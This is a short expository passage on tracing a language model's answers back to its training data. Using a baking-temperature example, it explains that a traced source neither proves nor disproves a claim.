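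Before changing anything, the developer has to establish that the traced text is false. The methods in this section trace true beliefs as well as they trace false ones, and a search for the source of "350°F" would also return a list of influential recipes. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating OLMoTrace's results as the cause of an answer or as evidence for it. A document may also be correct in its original context, or may quote a false claim to reject it.

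Knowing where a belief came from can make it easier to judge whether it is true. A thousand pages that copy one press release count as a single source, and a Wikipedia edit made just before a snapshot and soon reverted deserves suspicion. But a claim's source doesn't establish whether it is true, since even an honest author can be wrong and an anonymous comment may be right. To find out whether cakes bake at 450°F, someone has to consult a source they have reason to trust or test the temperature by baking a cake.
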